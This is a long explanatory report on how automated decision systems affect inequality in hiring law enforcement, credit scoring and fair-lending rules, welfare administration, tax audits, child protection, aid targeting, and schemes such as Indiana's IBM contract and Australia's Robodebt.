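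In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025. When auditors tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

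Two complaints are therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants who never learn that software rejected them have nothing to report. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some involving the auditors' independence or the data they had used. These possible violations concern the audit and disclosure rules and don't show that any of the tools discriminated.

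According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to fix the complaints process and examine bias audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 possible breaches.

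The department has since become more assertive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission.

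## Loan records and credit scoring

A hiring vendor's records usually end with a recommendation, but lenders also record whether each borrower repaid. Researchers can therefore check a scoring model's predictions against actual repayment, though not for applicants the lender refused.

Credit can be unequal in who gets a loan, what they pay for it, and whether it leaves them better off, and improving one of these doesn't always improve the others. Suppose a new model approves a $5,000 loan at 25 percent interest for a plumber whose bank would have refused him. He may come out ahead if he uses the money to repair his work van, but if he falls behind after six months, he may end up with a damaged credit record and a debt he can't pay. Most studies measure approvals, prices or defaults, and few follow borrowers long enough to show whether the loan left them better off.

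### Flexibility and triangulation

*Predictably Unequal?* by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), the best-known simulation, simulates what would happen if US mortgage lenders replaced a standard statistical model with machine learning. In a VoxEU summary of a 2018 draft, the researchers describe using data on about 10 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They compared a logit model, which gives each fact about a borrower a fixed weight, with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many branching sets of rules. Neither model used race, but both used facts such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

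The researchers counted borrowers as winners if the random forest rated them less likely to default than the logit model did. About 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers won, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

One possible explanation is triangulation, in which the model infers a borrower's race by combining permitted facts and then uses race to predict default. The other is flexibility, in which the model finds real patterns of risk that a simpler model can't represent, and those patterns are more common in some groups. An invented example with 1,000 borrowers shows how flexibility can produce a gap without triangulation.

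| Borrowers | Actual default rate | Simple model's estimate | Flexible model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with a good income and a large deposit | 2% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 200 with either a low income or a small deposit | 2% | 5.5% | 2% |
| 100 with both a low income and a small deposit | 13% | 9.5% | 13% |

The simple model can only add a fixed penalty for each disadvantage, and these estimates are its closest fit. Switching to the flexible model helps people with one disadvantage and hurts people with both. If Black borrowers more often have both, perhaps because past discrimination left their families with less wealth, fewer of them will benefit from the switch, even though the model has not inferred anyone's race.

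To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues first added each borrower's race to the simple model, then replaced that model with the random forest. If machine learning worked mainly by inferring race, adding race should have produced most of the improvement in accuracy, but it produced less than 10 percent of the improvement. This test measures accuracy across all borrowers, so it could understate a change that mattered a lot to a small group. If flexibility is the main cause, deleting variables that correlate with race would do little to close the gap.

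When the researchers simulated how lenders would use the predictions, machine learning was less favourable to Black and Hispanic borrowers in the interest rates charged on approved mortgages, but it helped disadvantaged groups get approved. In the earlier worked example, a more accurate model also raised approvals in both groups when the cut-off was strict.

### A simulation that pointed the other way

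In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a machine learning model with a widely used American credit score. They found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers and improved their standing. They attribute this to the model handling low-quality data better.

The baselines may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Fuster and colleagues gave the same information to two techniques, so only the technique changed. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a new model with a commercial product, so the improvement also reflects any faults in that product. A lender that already used a good in-house model might gain less.

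The mortgage records include only people whom a lender had already approved for a large loan, while credit scores also cover people with short or patchy credit records. The existing score may be least reliable for these people, so a better model would have the most errors to correct for them.

Finally, the two studies measure different outcomes. In the mortgage simulation, about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers gained, a smaller share than among white borrowers. A group's average can also improve when only half its members do. If five people's estimated risk falls by 4 percentage points and another five people's rises by 1, the average falls by 1.5 points. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, but both come from models that no lender was using.

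### A profit test at a working lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a large American online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The main sample is 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019. The records include every variable the software used and every monthly repayment, but not the software's risk score.

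Testing whether lenders treat groups fairly requires a fair comparison. Approval rates and interest rates can mislead because they may reflect differences in the groups' ability to repay. Default rates can also mislead. If a lender correctly refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 10 percent, approved borrowers will still default more often in a group with many members at 9 percent than in a group with many at 2 percent.

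Coots and colleagues instead compared profits on loans to different groups, building on Gary Becker's work. If a lender prices risk correctly, higher interest from risky borrowers should make up for their extra defaults, and loans to every group should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more has paid too much for its risk.

For example, suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses everything when a borrower defaults and wants to earn 8 percent. If it expects 5 percent of borrowers to default, it must charge 13.7 percent interest. At that rate, it will earn 9.1 percent from a group where 4 percent default, because it overestimated their risk and overcharged them. It will earn 6.9 percent from a group where 6 percent default.

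The platform earned 7.7 percent a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3 percent on loans to men and 9.1 percent on loans to women. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable prices and women got unfavourable ones. The gaps are modest. On an average balance of $5,000, the difference between women and men is about $40 a year.

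Despite this result, Black borrowers probably paid higher interest rates on average than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover the defaults that followed. The platform set slightly higher profit targets for riskier loans, and its targets for Black borrowers were among the highest.

To find the cause, Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the platform's variables, leaving out race and gender. It underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's prices fit the same pattern, as Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers charged the same rate, and women less often than men charged the same rate. The researchers also estimated that the profit gaps would have remained if everyone had accepted the first loan they asked for, so differences in how people shop for loans are unlikely to explain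 the gaps.

A model that does not use race or gender can make such errors when its variables leave out something that affects repayment. The missing factor may be whether a borrower has relatives who can cover a payment in a bad month, but the study could not identify the cause.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and stay about the same for women. US law also bars lenders from using race or gender in these decisions. A lender using these variables couldn't both treat applicants identically regardless of group and charge equally risky people the same price.

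The test covers only the price of loans that the platform made. A lender could turn away good Black applicants at random, charge the rest fairly and still pass. The platform also had to estimate each borrower's race and gender from names and other clues, since the law bars lenders from asking about them except on mortgages. Borrowers were repaying these loans during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pattern might differ in other years. But Coots and colleagues cite other research with similar results, including a 2025 study by Bakker and colleagues that found consumer credit scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk. That finding is in tension with Albanesi and Vamossy's, because correcting such an error would lower Black borrowers' standing.

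Repayment records can't show who benefited from a lending decision. A low price on a loan helps borrowers who repay, but those who default might have been better off if the lender had refused them.

### Mortgage prices and pandemic loans

Robert Bartlett, who worked on the audit of the online platform, had earlier found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied US mortgages with government-backed protection against default, so differences in default risk should not explain what lenders added to the price. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, summarise the study as finding that online lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than otherwise similar white borrowers, and that the gap was as large as at traditional lenders.

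Lending software can produce a racial price gap even when its risk model is accurate. It can learn to charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, and those people may be disproportionately Black or Latino. Coots and colleagues note that US courts have refused to accept such "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms. Their profit test is designed to catch this practice, which makes loans to the overcharged group more profitable.

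Research on who gets loans at all is more favorable to automation. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders gave small businesses government-guaranteed loans during the pandemic. Lenders bore no credit risk but still chose which firms to serve. Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Howell and colleagues suggest that automation made small loans worth processing, let banks reach more places and removed biased staff from the decision.

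This study is some of the best evidence that automation can narrow a gap, because it compares the same banks before and after the change. Firms that got a loan were also very likely better off, because the government forgave the loans if firms met conditions such as spending the money on wages. But the software processed applications and did not predict who would default, so the study is better evidence about replacing loan officers than about credit scoring.

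### Borrowers without a credit history

Many people have no credit score because they have never borrowed, and lenders won't lend to them because they have no score. Some lenders try to solve this problem by using alternative data, which is information from outside ordinary credit files.

*Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), compared the decisions of an American online lender that used such data with those of a more traditional model. Using the traditional model, the lender would have rejected more of its applicants and charged higher rates to those it approved. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. The researchers also report that the loans improved these borrowers' economic outcomes, an effect few credit studies examine.

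Chioda and colleagues point out that most online lenders still rely at least partly on conventional credit scores and have done little to reach people without one. They tested whether lenders could reach these people in Mexico, where only 37 percent of people have a bank account. They worked with RappiCard, a credit card issuer that is a joint venture between a bank and the delivery app Rappi. The data covered 686,277 people without a conventional credit score who applied for a card between November 2020 and November 2022. RappiCard had used simple rules to issue 136,062 cards to these applicants, and the researchers trained a model on the repayment records.

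The model used people's orders through the app and details such as their phone type and email provider. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The figure was 71 percent for people with two or fewer orders and 78 percent for those with 27 or more. People who can't afford deliveries may therefore benefit least from this kind of data.

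Mexico allows lenders to use gender in credit scoring, which American law forbids, so Chioda and colleagues could also train one model on women and another on men, and compare the results with those of a single model for everyone. The women's model approved 12.3 percent of the women the single model would reject, and rejected 4.0 percent of those the single model would approve. Together with the researchers' other figures, these rates imply that for every 1,000 women, about 56 would gain a card and 22 would lose one. Men's approvals barely changed, and the overall default rate stayed at about 10 percent.

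A single model for women and men can miss that the same behaviour predicts different things for each. Coots and colleagues found a similar error in the United States, where the model that ignored gender overestimated women's risk. The Mexican results come from a simulation, though RappiCard planned to adopt the new model. The study measured default but didn't measure how the cards affected the people who got them, so an extra approval doesn't necessarily make someone economically better off.

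### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The legal consequences of an unintended lending gap have changed in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and federal rules called Regulation B implement it. Since 1977, Regulation B had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. Under this test, lenders could use a practice with unequal effects only if it met a legitimate business need that they could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way.

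The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its Regulation B to state that the effects test does not apply, in a rule published on April 22, 2026, that took effect on July 21. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if a lender designs or uses it as a stand-in for a trait such as race, intending to help or harm people because of that trait. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes aimed at people who would otherwise be refused credit.

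In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB mainly argues that the wording of the credit law does not support disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under employment and housing laws that mention the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", but the credit law has no such phrase. The bureau says the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on congressional reports. It also argues that the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider race when setting policies, which may be unconstitutional, and discourages them from using AI models that could expand access to credit.

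Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics replied that the credit law bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, a phrase the Supreme Court used in its original disparate-impact ruling. They also cited a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says regulators under both parties had accepted the disparate-impact test for about 50 years. Other critics argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

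The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* quotes one observer who thinks the CFPB has "a strong argument". The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington, D.C., to overturn the rule. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second lawsuit (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

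Lenders may still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state laws, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other home loans. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a borrower's protection now depends much more on state law, unless a court rejects the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

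The online platform's software apparently overestimated women's risk by mistake. On the bureau's reading of the credit law, these women have no claim because nobody intended the error. The most direct correction, adding gender to the model, is still illegal.

The CFPB accepts that some people may be more likely to be refused credit or pay more for it. It expects other laws to limit the harm, and says it lacks the data to estimate how many people the change will affect.

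### Measuring the gaps from now on

Those data may become harder to get. The bureau expects lenders to spend less on testing their models for unequal effects, which it counts as a saving. For these tests, lenders often estimate customers' race from names and addresses because they can't ask. Several commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may continue, but it declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

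The rule doesn't ban such estimates, and lenders subject to state or housing law still have a reason to make them. But Coots and colleagues relied on estimates the platform had produced. If lenders stop making them, outside researchers will need enough personal information to make the estimates themselves, which lenders may be reluctant to share. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, another version of their study, notes that the profit test doesn't require access to a lender's risk model, but the test still requires repayment records and some way of telling which group each borrower belongs to.

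In 2010, Congress ordered lenders to report data on credit applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on May 1, 2026 removed prices and reasons for refusal from the required data. It also exempted some kinds of credit, including merchant cash advances, which a business repays from its future sales. Lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply. Researchers using the reports should then be able to compare how often different groups of owners get loans, but not what they pay or why lenders turned them down.

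## Measured effects in benefits, tax audits and aid

Governments often have later records of the people they stop paying or decide not to investigate, while lenders usually lose track of the people they refuse. Someone who loses food assistance may still file a tax return, and a child whose family was not investigated may still be treated in hospital. Researchers have linked such records to study what happens when an agency changes how it decides whom to pay, audit or investigate.

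### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process claims for food assistance (SNAP), cash for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, which pays medical costs for people on low incomes. The governor, Mitch Daniels, wanted to cut fraud and costs and let people apply without visiting an office. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

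The new system consisted of call centres, scanned documents and rigid rules, with no machine learning. Previously, one local caseworker had guided a family through the whole process. Now software put each task in a queue, and claimants spoke to a different person every time they called. According to Eubanks, staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters refusing or ending support didn't say what the mistake was. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman who lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP benefits because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain.

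The system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because of the problems and ended the contract that December. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares the counties the system reached with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients.

Their method, difference-in-differences, sets the percentage change in one group of counties against the change in the other. The figures below are invented.

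| | Enrolled before | Enrolled a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties without the system | 20,000 | 21,600 | +8% |
| Counties with the system | 10,000 | 9,180 | −8% |
| Counties with the system, if they had followed the others | 10,000 | 10,800 | +8% |

Enrolment in the counties with the system is an estimated 15 percent below the 10,800 they would otherwise have reached. A simple before-and-after comparison would have found a fall of only 8 percent. The choice of comparison mattered in Indiana because the Great Recession was pushing more people to apply while IBM's system was spreading.

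The counties with the system were poorer and more rural than those without it, but SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout. Unemployment also followed similar paths afterwards. Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Social Security and Medicare enrolment barely changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 percent, perhaps because claimants no longer heard about the programme from a caseworker.

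| Programme | How often recipients must renew | Effect after one year | Effect four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | −24% | None |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Medicaid | About every 12 months | −4% | −2% |

The losses were largest in the programmes that people had to renew most often. TANF recipients are also poorer on average, so they might have struggled more with any programme's paperwork. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid before the rollout. Over the next three years, this group's TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent and its SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, while its Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. Since the same people were in all three programmes, the difference must come mainly from the programmes' procedures.

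Medicaid had the smallest initial fall but the most lasting one. This effect is also the least certain of the three, because it stops being statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allow for the possibility that counties in the same rollout region shared other shocks. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* is a working paper that the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* has since accepted, so the published figures may differ slightly.

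### Who lost support

Economists disagree about whom paperwork deters. Some argue that it puts off people who don't need the money enough to spend hours on the phone, which would leave more for everyone else. Others argue that it stops the people who most need help, because illness, disability or stress makes forms and deadlines harder to manage.

Indiana's automated system mostly deterred better-off people from joining SNAP, but it removed needier people at renewal. Wu and Meyer used tax records from before the rollout to measure how well off people had been. In the automated counties, new recipients had incomes 8.9 percent lower than the comparison with other counties would predict, and more of them were disabled. People who left SNAP also had lower incomes than predicted, by 7.9 percent. They too were more often disabled, and they had been receiving support for longer.

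Wu and Meyer's explanation is that burdens deter both the least and the most needy, but at different stages. Many first-time applicants need help only briefly, while people who renew repeatedly tend to be those who can't manage without it.

People still receiving SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 2.8 percent lower than predicted, which looks like support reaching the right people. Indiana's overpayment rate also fell sharply compared with the national rate, so some of those deterred were probably not entitled to the benefits they had been getting. Neither figure shows how many disabled recipients lost their food assistance at renewal.

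A renewal process can have similar effects without any new software. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, compared SNAP recipients whose renewal interviews fell earlier or later in the month. A later date left less time to reschedule a missed interview and made people over 20 percent less likely to renew. Homonoff and Somerville found that those who lost support as a result were as needy as the average recipient and missed out on an average of $600 over the following year.

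### How the choice of target shapes tax audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which workers claim on their tax returns, is the largest US cash programme for people on low incomes. Claimants often face the paperwork later, if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits the claim. The IRS does nearly all these audits by post, and in about two thirds of them it holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the claimant doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

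*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. The result is a range because they calculated the gap in two ways, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it. North Carolina voter records, in which about 2.5 million of the taxpayers had stated their race, supported this approach.

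Most of the gap arose among people claiming the EITC. Software selects most of these audits without using race. Black claimants were more likely to have underpaid, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so underpayment did not explain the gap.

Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in what the main selection program looked for, which was people who had claimed too much in tax credits rather than people who had underpaid the most tax for any reason. To test this, they used nearly 72,000 thorough audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show who had underpaid. They simulated several ways of choosing 1.45 percent of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

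| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting tax returns for audit by total underpayment instead of overclaimed credits reverses the racial gap in audits. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error Black claimants made more often. The rules may contribute, because someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child. The largest total underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and those people are disproportionately not Black.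 Overclaims can't exceed the maximum credit, but hidden income has no such limit.

The prediction model also contributed to the gap, which is wider when audits are selected on predicted overclaims than on actual ones. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's details when the claimant is Black.

Non-response can further distort the selection of taxpayers for audit. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS counts an audit as successful when the taxpayer fails to answer. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, according to IRS officials. If the IRS uses those results to plan new audits, it may pursue people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe money.

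If the IRS switched targets, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. Checking a return with such income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the average audit would cost about $310 more. But it would also uncover about $10,200 in underpaid tax instead of $6,000, though the IRS would not necessarily collect all of that. The IRS would also need more experienced auditors. In 2025 its workforce fell from about 102,000 to about 74,000, according to PBS's *IRS faces challenges in 2026 tax season due to jobs cuts* (2026).

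The IRS (2023) wrote to Congress that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. It has since cut EITC audits and introduced a new scoring model. It also planned two machine learning trials, one targeting business expenses. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the agency's inspector general, found that the IRS had no results yet and had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor audited taxpayers' demographics every year. Fewer audits will reduce the burden on Black claimants, but the ratio of audit rates between racial groups could stay the same.

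### A risk score for child protection

A tax audit is a burden for the person selected, but a child-protection investigation may either frighten an innocent family or stop a child from being hurt. Missing a child in danger and investigating a safe family are both harmful mistakes.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county of a tool similar to the Pittsburgh model that Eubanks criticises. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the treatment group, but no scores for the other children.

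The score estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, from under 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 48 percent at a score of 20. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use race. It also didn't include the new allegation, which only the workers knew about. They could ignore the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 percent of cases.

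Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm, so the results didn't depend on the agency's own judgement. Children in the treatment group had 21 percent fewer hospital visits involving an injury, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is just statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index.

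When the workers had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without it. The workers did not investigate more families or send more investigators to children with high scores, but their choices differed in other ways. With the score, the teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new report. But they can't rule out that seeing any number reminded workers to think about the family's past.

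The evidence on inequality is weaker. Without the tool, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With it, the estimated gaps were at least 50 percent smaller, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in how the statistical software handled the test.

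Without the tool, Black children with low scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with low scores, but with it the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so a larger trial in a more diverse county would be needed to establish the size of the effect.

The researchers also simulated automatically investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. This would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated on their own, with no clear evidence that it would have reduced harm more. The benefits in the trial therefore came from combining the score with a team that could disagree with it.

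### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to the country's poorest people but had no register showing who they were. It could pay everyone in the poorest districts or everyone in certain occupations, but either approach would miss many poor people.

The government worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly to try using mobile phone records to decide who should receive aid. The researchers surveyed several thousand phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. The model then estimated how poor other users were, and the government sent payments by phone to those estimated to be the poorest. People did not have to document their income, as many aid programmes require.

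In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) compared this method with the alternatives by the share of poor people each would miss. The phone model missed 4 to 21 percent fewer than the geographic methods the government had considered. If one of those methods missed 60 out of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss between 47 and 58. But the phone model missed 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have required a full register of households. Phone data were therefore a better choice than geographic targeting in an emergency, but a country that can build a register would miss fewer poor people by using one.

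People without access to a phone could not benefit, and they may be among the poorest. The model can also rank only people whose records are available, so improving its accuracy would not help those whose records are missing.

A later randomised trial of the payments, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), found through surveys that the cash improved people's food security, mental health and view of their own economic position. The researchers could not detect these improvements when they used phone data to predict people's wellbeing. A model that can identify poor people may therefore be bad at detecting whether their lives have improved or got worse. A government that used old phone-based estimates to decide who should stop receiving help could easily make mistakes.

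### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to use a system called Smart Check to flag social assistance applications for further investigation. Officials hoped it would help them catch more errors while investigating fewer people and treating groups equally. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), MIT Technology Review describes how the city consulted experts and benefit recipients, chose a model whose reasoning people could inspect, and left out nationality and gender.

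The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers gave different weights to the past cases in the training data, and the gap in their tests shrank. The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it later that year.

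A correction that works on old cases may not work for new applicants. Here, officials had already chosen to investigate the old cases, so those cases may not have resembled the applications the model would face. The pilot was also small, which makes the new pattern of bias less certain than the model's failure to improve on caseworkers. Still, the city found both problems before it relied on the system, by comparing the model with the caseworkers it would have assisted.

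### Targets, procedures and models

In the tax study, changing the model's target shifts the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants more than four times as much as perfecting its predictions. When the target is overclaimed credits, replacing the predictions with perfect knowledge narrows the gap from 1.75 percentage points to 1.08. Using imperfect predictions of total underpayment instead moves the gap from 1.75 points to −1.26, which means that Black claimants are audited less often than others.

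Procedures mattered more than prediction in Indiana, which had no learned model, and probably in Colorado, where workers consulted the score but did not follow it. Amsterdam's developers adjusted their model for fairness but still trained it on the results of past investigations. In Togo, the model itself helped the government reach people it would otherwise have missed, because the alternatives were crude.

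Both the results and the strength of the evidence vary. The Indiana and Colorado studies compared people under a working system with similar people outside it. The racial gap in US tax audits is real, but the proposed remedy has only been simulated. Togo used its model to pay people, though the researchers had to estimate whom the other methods would have reached. It is therefore clearer that Indiana's procedures took support away from people who needed it than how many more poor people a phone model would reach in another country.

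## Inquiries into automated benefit and debt systems that failed

Wu and Meyer could measure the losses in Indiana because some counties never got the new system. Researchers have no such comparison when a government introduces a system everywhere at once. Most of the evidence on Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS comes instead from courts, auditors and official inquiries.

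### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The software used fixed rules and had no learned model. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, describes the steps in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period such as a year, and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. The department issued a debt to anyone who did not give enough information, and the government could collect it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

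Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in each fortnight, so calculating them from average annual earnings can give badly wrong amounts. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
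|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid, and correctly due | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| False overpayment | – | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,200. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Few claimants had the steady earnings that income averaging requires. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports data that the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed for the royal commission, a public inquiry that reported on the scheme in 2023. Among people who had earnings while on benefits, the share with a stable income all year ranged from under 3 percent for youth payments to between 5 and 10 percent for parenting payments.

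The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) explains that officers had previously examined each mismatch and obtained records from employers, and that the law required the government to prove a debt. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. Many simply paid, while others never received the letters because they had left benefits and moved house.

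Deanna Amato, a former student, learned of her debt of just over A$3,200 when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. After she went to court, the department asked her employers for their records, cut the debt to A$1.48 and later dropped it entirely. The Federal Court ruled in her case in November 2019 that income averaging was unlawful.

### What Robodebt took and what the state repaid

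According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the royal commission's higher count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

Under a settlement announced in 2020, the government refunded the money it had wrongly collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. According to Whiteford, about 400,000 people were eligible for a share. The A$112 million also had to cover legal costs, so the average share was below A$280.

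The royal commission then released documents that supported a more serious claim, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. The government settled before any court tried that claim. In June 2026 Beach approved up to A$475 million in further compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, that leaves an average of about A$3,500 each.

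Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who lost money to debts that averaging created or inflated, and A$1,000 for others who can show that a debt harmed them. Beach noted many documented deaths connected with these debts. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

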